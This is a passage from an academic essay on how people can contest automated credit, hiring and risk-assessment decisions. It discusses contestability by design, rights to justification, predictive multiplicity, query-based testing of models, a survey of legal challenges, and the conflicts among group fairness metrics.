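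The first of these gaps is a problem for their argument, because one of their two complaints was that metrics are hard to understand. An applicant who cannot interpret a ratio of 0.79 will also find it hard to choose among several metrics and a dozen attributes. If a regulator builds the tools, explains the results to her and takes over when the dialogue fails, she is relying on an institution again. The remaining difference from the audit view is that she decides what the institution investigates and that somebody owes her a reply.

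### Building systems that people can challenge

Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues want contestation built into a system as well as offered after a decision. The idea goes back to Marco Almada's 2019 proposal for "contestability by design". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes this as bringing a representative sample of the people concerned into the design process, where they could detect risks before the software had refused anyone. Borrowers might object at that stage to how the lender estimates who will repay. A successful objection would protect every later applicant, much as an audit would, and leave fewer people with a reason to appeal.

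Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and drew from it five features that a contestable system should have:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools with which affected people or third parties can scrutinise the system

They add six practices for developers, which run from precautions before development to oversight by outsiders.

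One safeguard is a second automated system, outside the organisation's control, that every decision must pass through. If a public model would have approved 10 of the 58 women the lender refused, those 10 files could go to a person for review without anyone having to complain. The second system would also keep a record of all decisions for outsiders to study. Alfrink and colleagues cite Sarra's view that putting a human in the loop is not enough. Sarra holds that contesting a decision requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, which a reviewer cannot have without hearing from the applicant.

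Other designers start from existing procedures. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) takes Australian administrative law, which the country has refined over some 40 years, as a model for challenging algorithmic decisions. Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft AI ethics framework, which made contestability a separate principle. The contributors disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals, and they expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Most of them were academics or businesses, so the study offers little evidence of what refused applicants want. Alfrink and colleagues present their own framework as a starting point that others still have to test.

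Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that an explanation does not show whether a decision broke any rules. They propose that each organisation write its legal and ethical obligations in advance as precise, checkable conditions, which they call a compliance contract. When someone contests a decision, the organisation would check whether the software met those conditions in that case.

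Lufthansa's pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority looked into complaints and cleared the airline, but did not accept that the software's autonomy made any difference. A compliance contract might require the airline to sell out cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and to keep fares in each price tier within 30% of their average on the same route and day over the previous five years. A passenger's complaint would then have a definite answer, as long as the airline had kept full records.

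The method suits complaints that a lender misapplied its own rule, but it is less help to an applicant who thinks the rule is wrong. If the contract sets the risk limit at 0.7 and her score was 0.8, the check will show that the lender followed the contract, but she won't learn why the limit is 0.7.

### What the lender would owe her if it were right

Suppose the lender rejected the applicant because it correctly predicted that she would default. If only accuracy mattered, nobody would have wronged her. Defenders of a right to reasons think the lender may still owe her something, though they disagree about what.

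One view is that people affected by an automated decision still need to be shown that it is right. Henin, a French civil servant who has studied France's software for allocating donated hearts, developed this view with the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer. In their account, a justification aims to convince someone that a decision is good, so the decision-maker has to name a norm independent of the system and give evidence that the decision satisfies it. In their prototype, Algocate, a person can contest a credit decision and the system responds by citing such norms.

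The legal scholar Bayamlioglu argues that facts alone do not provide reasons for action. An income of 900, for example, becomes a reason to refuse a loan only when the lender adds a rule about what income a loan of that size requires. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) conclude in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that a person who wants to contest a decision therefore needs to see its rationale as well as how the system works.

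A lender may justify a decision by standards that the customer doesn't accept. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) describes a bank that defends a refusal by citing its model's past success, and a customer who doubts that such models are a sound basis for judging her. Letting the bank's standards prevail would make accountability a formality, but letting the customer's prevail would allow anyone with unusual standards to block even an accurate and responsible system.

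Binns proposes public reason, an idea from political philosophy, as a solution. It requires people who exercise power over others to justify their rules by principles that all reasonable people could accept, despite their differences over religion, morality and much else. A bank would have to defend its data, error rates and thresholds in those terms. If it could say only that a neural network had produced the refusal, it might fail by default. An accurate prediction would not be enough, because the bank must also justify using that kind of prediction to refuse someone.

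Public reason also limits what the applicant can demand. Binns imagines a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion. A new scoring system, trained on data without that bias, makes it harder for him to find a home. He may feel wronged, but he cannot state his complaint in terms that others should accept. If officials apply this limit, it would answer part of Huq's worry that they will give way to whoever protests.

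The philosopher Rainer Forst goes further and treats justification as a basic moral right. In *The Right to Justification*, he holds that nobody may subject another person to a norm without reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means the lender may not claim for itself what it denies to her, or assume that she shares its interests. Generality means it may not exclude the objections of anyone affected. Even if the lender is correct to refuse her, it treats her as someone it owes no justification if it will not answer her questions.

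*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives a more practical reason, which is people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust their conduct to the rules. Vredenburgh thinks this matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid. Self-advocacy requires explanations of what the rules are, what justifies them and how they led to a result, and Vredenburgh argues that institutions can provide these without an unreasonable burden. Without an explanation, an applicant who is correctly refused cannot plan for her next application or argue for a different rule.

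How far this covers a private loan depends on the market. An applicant refused by one lender can try others, but she cannot avoid a credit score that they all use. The argument also depends on whether explanations do what Vredenburgh wants them to do. An applicant who plans around a false or oversimplified account of the lender's rules may end up worse off than if she had received none. *No right to an explanation* argues more broadly that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Its targets include the version of the right based on public reason.

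The epistemic version of the argument appeals to rights to goods such as information, knowledge and understanding, which Lani Watson defends in *The Right to Know*. On this view, a lender that refuses an applicant wrongs her by withholding information she is entitled to, even if the information would have confirmed the refusal.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to measure some related wrongs, mainly on online platforms. One is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads an audience to believe a speaker less than she deserves. If r is the speaker's reliability and c the credibility she receives, the shortfall is

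Δ = |r − c|

Suppose women state their incomes accurately 90% of the time, but the lender's fraud check treats their statements as 60% reliable, a shortfall of 0.3. The lender might correctly refuse a woman because of her defaults and still have discounted her word because she is a woman. Quaresmini and colleagues argue that such shortfalls can persist in a system that meets the standard fairness constraints, because these concern predictions and outcomes.

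Lawyers also argue from due process, the principle that authorities must give people a hearing before or after taking something important from them. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban use this principle to defend a right to contest AI decisions, and criticise American proposals for largely ignoring individual due process in favour of regulating whole systems. European data protection law already contains such a right for some automated decisions. A hearing is needed even when the outcome is correct, because nobody can be confident that it is correct until the affected person has had a chance to object. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that complaints from affected people act as "fire alarms", giving a system's operators feedback they need to correct it.

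In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers whether the public will accept being governed by AI at all. Abiri argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary without reasons that people can follow, so people need accessible ways to challenge decisions, an impartial review and effective redress. This is a claim about what people believe, and a system may win their acceptance without deserving it. Abiri also asks for less than Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues do. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, Abiri would accept stable published principles, short letters of reasons for serious decisions and a predictable second look.

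These arguments do not all support the same requirements. Vredenburgh's self-advocate might get most of what she needs from a clear public rulebook and a note of which rule applied to her, without any dialogue. Forst and Binns require reasons of a certain quality, so a hearing that produced bad reasons would not satisfy them. The due process argument requires a hearing even if the lender's reasons are excellent. Suárez-Ferreira and colleagues argue for both contestation and justification, so they need more than one of these arguments to succeed.

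### Diabetes and reoffending

Their case also depends on telling warranted differences from unwarranted ones, and their own examples raise problems for that distinction. In the longer preprint, they write that software predicting reoffending may give African Americans higher risk scores, and that this is unjustified because no evidence suggests that ethnicity makes anyone more likely to reoffend. They then cite research that Indian-Americans are more prone to diabetes. Because the base rates differ in that case, treating the groups differently could be "justified discrimination based on empirical evidence".

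The two examples use different tests. The reoffending example considers whether ethnicity causes the outcome, while the diabetes example considers only whether the rates differ between groups. The reoffending scores might pass the second test, since the recorded two-year reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants in the Florida records that Alexandra Chouldechova analysed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). The diabetes example would need more evidence to pass the first test, because a higher rate in a group does not show that belonging to the group causes the disease.

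Binns discusses the same distinction using a European court case about insurance. Women may on average drive more responsibly than men, but being a woman is not the "real cause" of careful driving, so some people will think it wrong to set premiums by sex, however reliable the correlation. Binns does not take a side, but suggests asking whether a causal link is well enough established for citizens generally to accept it as a reason to treat people differently.

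Better ways to separate the two examples include comparing the quality of the records and what happens to the person. Reoffending data depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they arrest, while a blood test for diabetes is less open to that kind of distortion. A doctor who uses the higher rate to offer a patient an earlier test is helping her, but a judge may use a higher score to keep a defendant in jail. Many people would object if an insurer used the same diabetes figures to charge the patient more.

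This supports the claim that metrics and base rates cannot settle whether a difference is fair, but it also means that "empirical evidence" cannot. The lender could cite the diabetes example and say that women's lower repayment rate is evidence for holding them to a stricter limit. The applicant would answer that she should not face a stricter limit because of what other women do with their loans. The framework lets her object and obliges the lender to reply, but it contains no rule for deciding which of them is right.

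## The view that people need evidence they can test

An applicant and a lender may never agree on whether a limit is fair, but they have a better chance of agreeing on whether the lender applied it correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore take the lender's rules as given and hold the lender to them. If the lender aims to lend to people who will repay, and the applicant has good evidence that she will, the lender should reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can hardly dismiss an argument based on its own principles.

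### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the lender's decision with two decisions it would make if it knew more. They write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

The normatively correct decision fits what will actually happen. The lender approves everyone who will repay and nobody else:

d*(i) = y(i)

Here y(i) is 1 if person i will repay. "Normative" refers only to the lender's aim, which other people may think is bad.

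Since the lender cannot see the future, it sets a limit τ on how likely repayment must be. The epistemically correct decision applies that limit to p(x), the true chance of repayment for someone with the applicant's true characteristics x:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The actual decision uses what the lender has, which is an estimate p̂ from its model and the recorded characteristics x̃:

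d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose chance of repaying is below 50%. The model puts one applicant's chance at 45%, so the lender refuses her, but 60% of people with her characteristics repay. The refusal is epistemically wrong because the model underestimated her chance. If she would have defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck. She cannot prove that she would have repaid, so she will usually have to show that the lender misjudged her characteristics or recorded them wrongly.

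### Why the usual explanations are too weak

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested in 2018 that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced an example using a public set of 1,000 German credit records. They used a deliberately poor model, which was right about 68% of applicants in a test where approving everybody would have been right about 70%. The model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk, so something was wrong with the model. But the mistake could lie in the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

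They prove that this problem is general. Say that a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant, and that x is also the applicant's true chance of repaying. The limit is 0.5. The lender's faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual explanation, which tells her that she would have got the loan at 0.26:

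| | Applicant | Her counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| x, the true chance of repaying | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Epistemically correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |

She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. She is right and has found an error, but correcting it would mean refusing the other person too.

Two other popular methods have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one person's file to show which facts push the estimate up or down. For someone at 0.6 in the example, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. The model's estimates are wrong between 0.5 and 0.7, but it still correctly approves everyone in that range. Anchors looks for a few facts that fix the model's decision for almost all similar files. If those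 facts conflict with a sound rule of thumb, the model decides some nearby file wrongly, but that file may not be the applicant's.

All three results assume that the person's intuition is sound, but it often isn't. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income can go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

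The proofs concern mistaken predictions, not discrimination. If changing only the applicant's recorded ethnic origin would have got her the loan, Huang and Grote think she may demand a review, even if some smaller change to her file would also have worked. Her complaint does not depend on whether she would have repaid.

A counterfactual explanation may still need support from other evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To build a case, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. He also had to show that his disorder had lowered the result and had little to do with the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs as evidence. Another candidate with the same test result and the same explanation, but no such reports, would have a much weaker case.

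### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity, where models that are equally accurate overall make different decisions about the same person. This happens because developers make many choices that their data cannot settle, including the random number that starts the training. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin, except that the developer tosses the coin while designing the model.

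Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them approve the applicant. Her characteristics warrant either approval or refusal. If they warrant approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are. So at least 30 are wrong, whichever is the case. In general,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

and here the estimate is min{0.30, 0.70} = 0.30. A lender that picks one of these models at random has an estimated chance of at least 30% of deciding wrongly on her characteristics.

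That figure describes the lender's procedure before it picks a model, not the probability that the refusal she has already received is wrong. If her characteristics warrant refusal, the lender happened to pick one of the 70 models that classified her correctly. The bound cannot exceed 50%, so it cannot show that a refusal was probably mistaken.

It also depends on the facts in her file being correct and on the lender having no good reason to prefer the model it used. The lender must draw the comparison models at random from the same development process, without looking at her file. Otherwise it could keep adding models that refuse her until the disagreement looked small. With only a few models, the estimate tends to be too low.

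The reason for the disagreement also matters. If all 100 estimates fall between 48% and 52%, she is a borderline case, which any limit will produce. If they range from 20% to 80%, the lender knows very little about people like her, which is a better reason to have someone look at her file. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the disagreement in each case, but they don't specify how much disagreement should reverse a decision.

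Agreement among the models doesn't show that their prediction is correct. If the lender's old records are skewed against part-time workers, all 100 models may wrongly refuse her, and the bound will be zero. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct.

Choosing a different model of similar accuracy can change the prediction for some people. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff judge whether people are likely to return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. Two randomly chosen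 models gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, although they often weighted the same facts very differently.

For the remaining 30% or so, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. Most of these people were close to the limit. Earlier studies, including some of the American tool COMPAS, often found much more disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest that they found less partly because they accepted only models that had small gaps in error rates between groups and in which signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score. The agreement did not make the predictions reliable, since the models they started their search from were right about only 65% of the people released in 2019.

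Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would. Compared with their original models, this reduced the share of non-returners wrongly classed as likely to return from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returners it missed from 17% to 31%. Under the same rule, the lender would have to approve the applicant, since 30 models favour her. But they rely on the principle that courts should resolve doubt in a defendant's favour, and a lender that approved everyone favoured by just one model in 100 would make more bad loans.

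Fairness metrics may make predictions about individuals more arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which imposing a group metric had this effect, though the Catalan results suggest that it does not always happen. When it does, a lender could improve its ratio of 0.79 while leaving more of its applicants' results to chance.

A lender could measure the disagreement without any special method. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend retraining a model with different starting points, settings or samples of the data, and recording how much the results conflict for each person. They argue that the European Union's AI Act already calls for information on how accurate a high-risk system is for specific people. They propose that developers give the results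 to the organisations that use the system, so a refused applicant would still depend on the lender to tell her.

Such a disclosure could embarrass a lender. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the position of a lender whose model refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would approve. The lender can justify using a model with that level of accuracy, but may have no reason for using the one that refused the applicant.

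### A wrong fact or a missing one

The applicant can also accept the model and dispute her file. Suppose again that one of her two recorded defaults belongs to another woman. The SHAP breakdown of her risk score gave one figure for both defaults together, so it doesn't show what a single default would add. Someone has to correct the file and run the model again. If the new score is under the limit, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the original decision was epistemically wrong. The proof assumes that the model decides correctly, which a lender couldn't deny without questioning its own system.

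To test a lender's decision, an applicant needs to see every fact the lender used and to have what-if access, meaning that she can submit a limited number of altered files and see the results. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. They recommend a simpler step, having the bank ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date.

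This argument is hard to combine with the one from multiplicity. To prove that a wrong entry led to a wrong decision, the applicant has to assume that the model is right, while the bound on multiplicity rests on the assumption that her file is right. She can still present both arguments to the lender as alternatives, as lawyers often do.

Overruling evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use. The lender's software may leave out rent, for example, so the applicant sends proof that she has paid hers on time for ten years. She claims that counting this fact too would put her chance of repaying above the limit, not that the lender misread the facts it had. In Huang and Grote's medical example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, probably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that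 in his case leaves the body with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him.

Freiesleben and colleagues defend evidence that people can test by citing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using extra facts will not, on average, lead a lender with perfect estimates to make more mistakes.

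The proof works for a limit of 50%, but a stricter limit can reverse the result. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have a 91% chance. It approves them all, and 18 default. Suppose instead that extra facts show that 100 of them have a 93% chance and the other 100 have an 89% chance. The lender approves only the first group, of whom 7 default, and refuses the second, of whom 89 would have repaid. Its mistakes rise from 18 to 96. A 90% limit implies that one bad loan costs the lender as much as nine lost good customers, so its losses by that measure fall from 162 to 152. The lender is better off by its own standards, but the 89 refused applicants who would have repaid are worse off.

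A right to submit evidence would avoid much of this harm, because applicants could leave out facts that count against them. The lender would then have to account for the omissions. The lender also has no model that can process whatever people send, so an applicant must explain why, for example, ten years of rent payments make her a better risk, and the two sides negotiate. Any such process will still wrongly refuse some applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a person whose finances all point to default but who will win the lottery and repay.

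Freiesleben and colleagues believe that Europeans may already have rights to most of this evidence under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 lets people express their point of view on certain fully automated decisions and contest them. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to express a view as covering extra evidence. They also argue that the right to an explanation should cover anything that helps a person understand the decision, including what-if access and the level of disagreement between models. Under Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Freiesleben and colleagues take this to support letting people see their files. They present these readings as an interpretation, and the text of Article 22 mentions neither disagreement between models nor what-if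 access.

### A right to question the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, reads current practice less hopefully. Stewart, an independent researcher, finds that Article 22 mostly gets people explanations, and that American credit law likewise tells consumers why a lender refused them without letting them check. Stewart places this gap among five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| What goes wrong | Example | Stewart's remedy |
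|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The lender gives no reason. | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | The applicant hears "insufficient credit history" and cannot check it. | Access to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | She can show a mistake, but has nobody to show it to. | A compulsory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | The reviewer can decide her appeal on any basis. | Published standards and precedents |
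| Standards without a remedy | A credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on her record. | A duty to correct it |

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation" to fill the gap in the second row. The affected person, rather than the organisation, chooses which changes to test. She has 30 days after a harmful decision to request access to a test version of the system, where she can alter her application and see the new score. She does not see the model's workings or its training data. The organisation must test her files on the version that decided her case, and if it has not kept that version, the reviewer presumes in her favour.

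Stewart illustrates the proposal with Maria, an imaginary engineer of 58. An employer's software gives her 0.42, and she needed 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time:

| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

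Three of these changes would have got her through. Under Stewart's rules, she can appeal if a change that should be irrelevant turns a rejection into a pass. She can also appeal if such a change moves her more than 15 percentiles among the applicants, or more than 5 if she was already near the cutoff, or if at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer must then justify the difference, or she gets relief.

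Some of Maria's results are stronger evidence than others. The later graduation year gives her a higher score for a shorter career, which is hard to explain except by age. The new name changes both her apparent sex and ethnic origin, so she would need further tests to separate their effects. The last change replaces older programming tools with newer ones, and an employer could reasonably answer that it wants people who know the newer ones. Stewart accepts that the two sides will often dispute whether a change should matter, and leaves the question to an adjudicator.

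The tests also don't prove that she deserved the job. They show how the software responds to files similar to hers, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider that too little evidence to reverse a decision on grounds of accuracy. Stewart asks for less evidence because a suspicious result only starts an appeal. Huang and Grote, who also want people to choose their own queries, set the same standard. They add that people may not know which of their circumstances matter. Behm, for example, might not have realised that his disorder was relevant to a personality test, and a case worker could have suggested checking.

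### Fifty queries

Stewart would allow only 50 queries per decision, to keep people from copying the model or finding out which lie would get them approved. A standard set of tests for sex, ethnic origin, age and disability would use 10 to 15 queries, leaving the rest for people to test their own suspicions. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would reveal less than 1% of the behavior of a model with 10 to 50 inputs.

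That answers the worry about copying well, but the worry about lying less well. If the applicant knows that the monthly income she needs is between 900 and 1,900 euros, she can find it to the nearest euro in about ten queries by halving the range each time. She could then falsely claim that income to a lender that relies on what applicants write, though a lender that checks payslips has little to fear. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge, so wider access could deepen existing inequalities.

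Stewart answers that honest applicants want fair treatment for the qualifications they have. Civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, and the gaming that critics predicted did not follow. But trained testers who aren't looking for a home do most of this testing. Stewart also suggests a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications. Taken literally, that would let Maria use only ten of her 50 queries in her 30-day testing period.

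Organisations could also cheat. An employer might program its test version to ignore age while the real version still penalised it, much as some carmakers rigged emissions tests. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests, and would require logs that show whether the two versions treat the same file alike.

### Evidence from 168 cases

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 about automated decisions in areas including hiring, housing and policing. Stewart recorded whether the people challenging the system had obtained evidence about how it worked, and whether they won a judgment, an order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still going on. In the rest, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. That one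 success was over mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in California, and it followed a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with access to evidence won 94% of the time, both after a detailed explanation and after none. They lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

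Stewart warns that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the records. Challengers who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a complaint already looks strong. Government agencies had access in every finished case, but they also have legal powers and money, and can choose their targets.

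The coding adds to the problem. In doubtful cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with strong cases were therefore more likely to count as having evidence. Some of the successes also have little to do with contesting a decision. Stewart lists, apparently twice, the New York comptroller's audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144, which did not get any rejected candidate reconsidered.

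Stewart coded all the cases alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 47 got the same answer on access, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that another researcher would agree. The paper counts 11 finished cases without access in one table and 13 in another, but its full list contains 14. Stewart also says access was not enough in three lost cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but lists all three as having had no access. None of this changes the overall pattern, since success is rare whether the count is 1 in 11 or 1 in 14. But a handful of cases, including *State v. Loomis*, in which a defendant could not examine the risk score used at his sentencing, is too few to support a precise success rate.

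Evidence was not always enough to win a case. Six cases against online platforms failed even though, by Stewart's account, the courts had examined the algorithms in detail. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

### What it would cost

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their proposals would burden lenders. Each extra model would have to meet the same legal standards as the one in use, what-if access might expose trade secrets, and someone would have to read everything applicants submitted. But they argue that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

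Training the models may be the smallest of these costs, at least for simple systems. Singh and Castillo allowed about 60 hours of computing for their 78 models. A lender with a much larger model would need more computing time, but it could reuse the same set of models for all its applicants.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. A system that returns only scores hides its workings from any one person, but people can pool their results. Huang and Grote report that someone with enough answers may be able to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. Limiting queries reduces that risk but also makes an applicant less likely to find the evidence she needs.

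Stewart uses existing rights to estimate the cost of handling challenges. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, one for every 25 people who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to process. On that basis, Stewart expects the testing systems to cost less than a tenth of what an organisation spends on deploying its software. The comparison probably understates the cost, because checking whether a debt belongs to someone is quick, while Maria's employer would have to explain why its software favours recent graduates, and an adjudicator would have to assess the answer.

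### Where evidence stops and reasons are needed

In practice, Freiesleben and colleagues agree on much with the advocates of contestation and justification. Both sides would let the applicant see what the lender recorded about her, test altered versions of her file and put her findings to someone who must respond. They differ over what can settle the dispute. On the view that people need evidence they can test, the lender should approve the loan once she proves that the second default is not hers and that the corrected file passes, and she doesn't need to hear why the limit is where it is.

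She does need to hear it if her complaint is about the limit. Freiesleben and colleagues do not deny that people can object to a lender's rules, or that old discrimination in the data can taint even an epistemically correct decision, but they leave those objections to others. By the lender's figures for a single day, 25 of the 105 people it refused would have repaid, and evidence of error could in principle help them. The other 80 would learn, at most, that the lender was right by its own standards, which would not answer those who think the standards are unfair.

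Stewart's proposal depends more directly on justification, because the employer must give a reason when a test result is suspicious. Maria can ask why her graduation year matters instead of making a general complaint of unfairness. Someone must still decide whether the employer's answer is good enough, and Stewart leaves the standard for that decision to later research.

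## What a fairness number or verdict shows about one person's decision

Of the 58 women the lender refused in the table's group B, 10 (17%) would have repaid. Of the 47 men it refused in group A, 15 (32%) would have repaid. A refused man is therefore nearly twice as likely as a refused woman to have been refused by mistake, even though the lender approved women at a lower rate. If the applicant asks whether the lender was wrong about her, she can learn from these figures only that it was wrong about roughly one in six of the women it refused. A real lender would know even less, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

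Supporters of audits can use fairness metrics because they want to repair the whole system. Those who favor contestation or testable evidence want to know what happened in a particular person's case, and they doubt that a metric or a verdict helps much with that.

### Two women trade decisions

Suppose the applicant is one of the 10 refused women who would have repaid. If the lender swapped her decision with that of an approved woman who would also repay, the applicant would get the loan and the other woman would be refused, but the table would stay the same. The lender would still approve 42 women, 30 of whom would repay, so statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive value parity would not change. If the two women also swapped scores, calibration would not change either, because each score would still belong to a woman who would repay.

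The swap works because group metrics count people without recording who they are. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden notes that Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the combined statistics of predictions, outcomes and groups. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose which 10 of the 40 women who would repay are refused, and all of them produce the same metrics. The applicant is refused in a quarter of them.

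Using smaller groups only partly helps. If the applicant works part-time and the other woman doesn't, swapping their outcomes changes the figures for part-time women, but swapping the outcomes of two part-time women would not. The argument fails only when each group contains one person, and then the metric only records the applicant's refusal.

Good values on fairness metrics don't show that the lender decided sensibly. A lender that approved applicants by lottery, giving each a 50% chance, could expect to satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a similar complaint about hiring software. Vendors advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it scored the same recording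 much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

### Why the metrics conflict

The lender passes equalized odds and fails predictive value parity, and it could not have passed both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an equation about scores that predict reoffending. In the lender's terms:

- p is the share of a group that would repay;
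- PPV is the share of approved people who would repay;
- FNR is the share of those who would repay that the lender refuses;
- FPR is the share of those who would not repay that it approves.

In a group of N people, pN would repay, and the lender approves (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each of these good loans it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones. Multiplying gives the number of bad loans, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who would not repay gives

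FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The table's figures fit:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 60/40 = 1.50 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 8/45 = 0.18 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product (FPR) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The base rates determine the first row, so it differs between the groups. If the lender keeps both error rates equal, the second row must differ too, with approvals right more often for men. If the lender instead wanted approvals to be right equally often, while still approving 75% of the women who would repay, it could approve only about 5 of the 60 women who would not. That is 9%, compared with 20% of the men who would not repay, so equalized odds would no longer hold.

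In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. This is possible because, as Chouldechova shows, when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for each group must have unequal rates of false positives, false negatives or both.

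Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind decisions. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and people who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if both groups would repay at the same rate or the lender predicts repayment perfectly.

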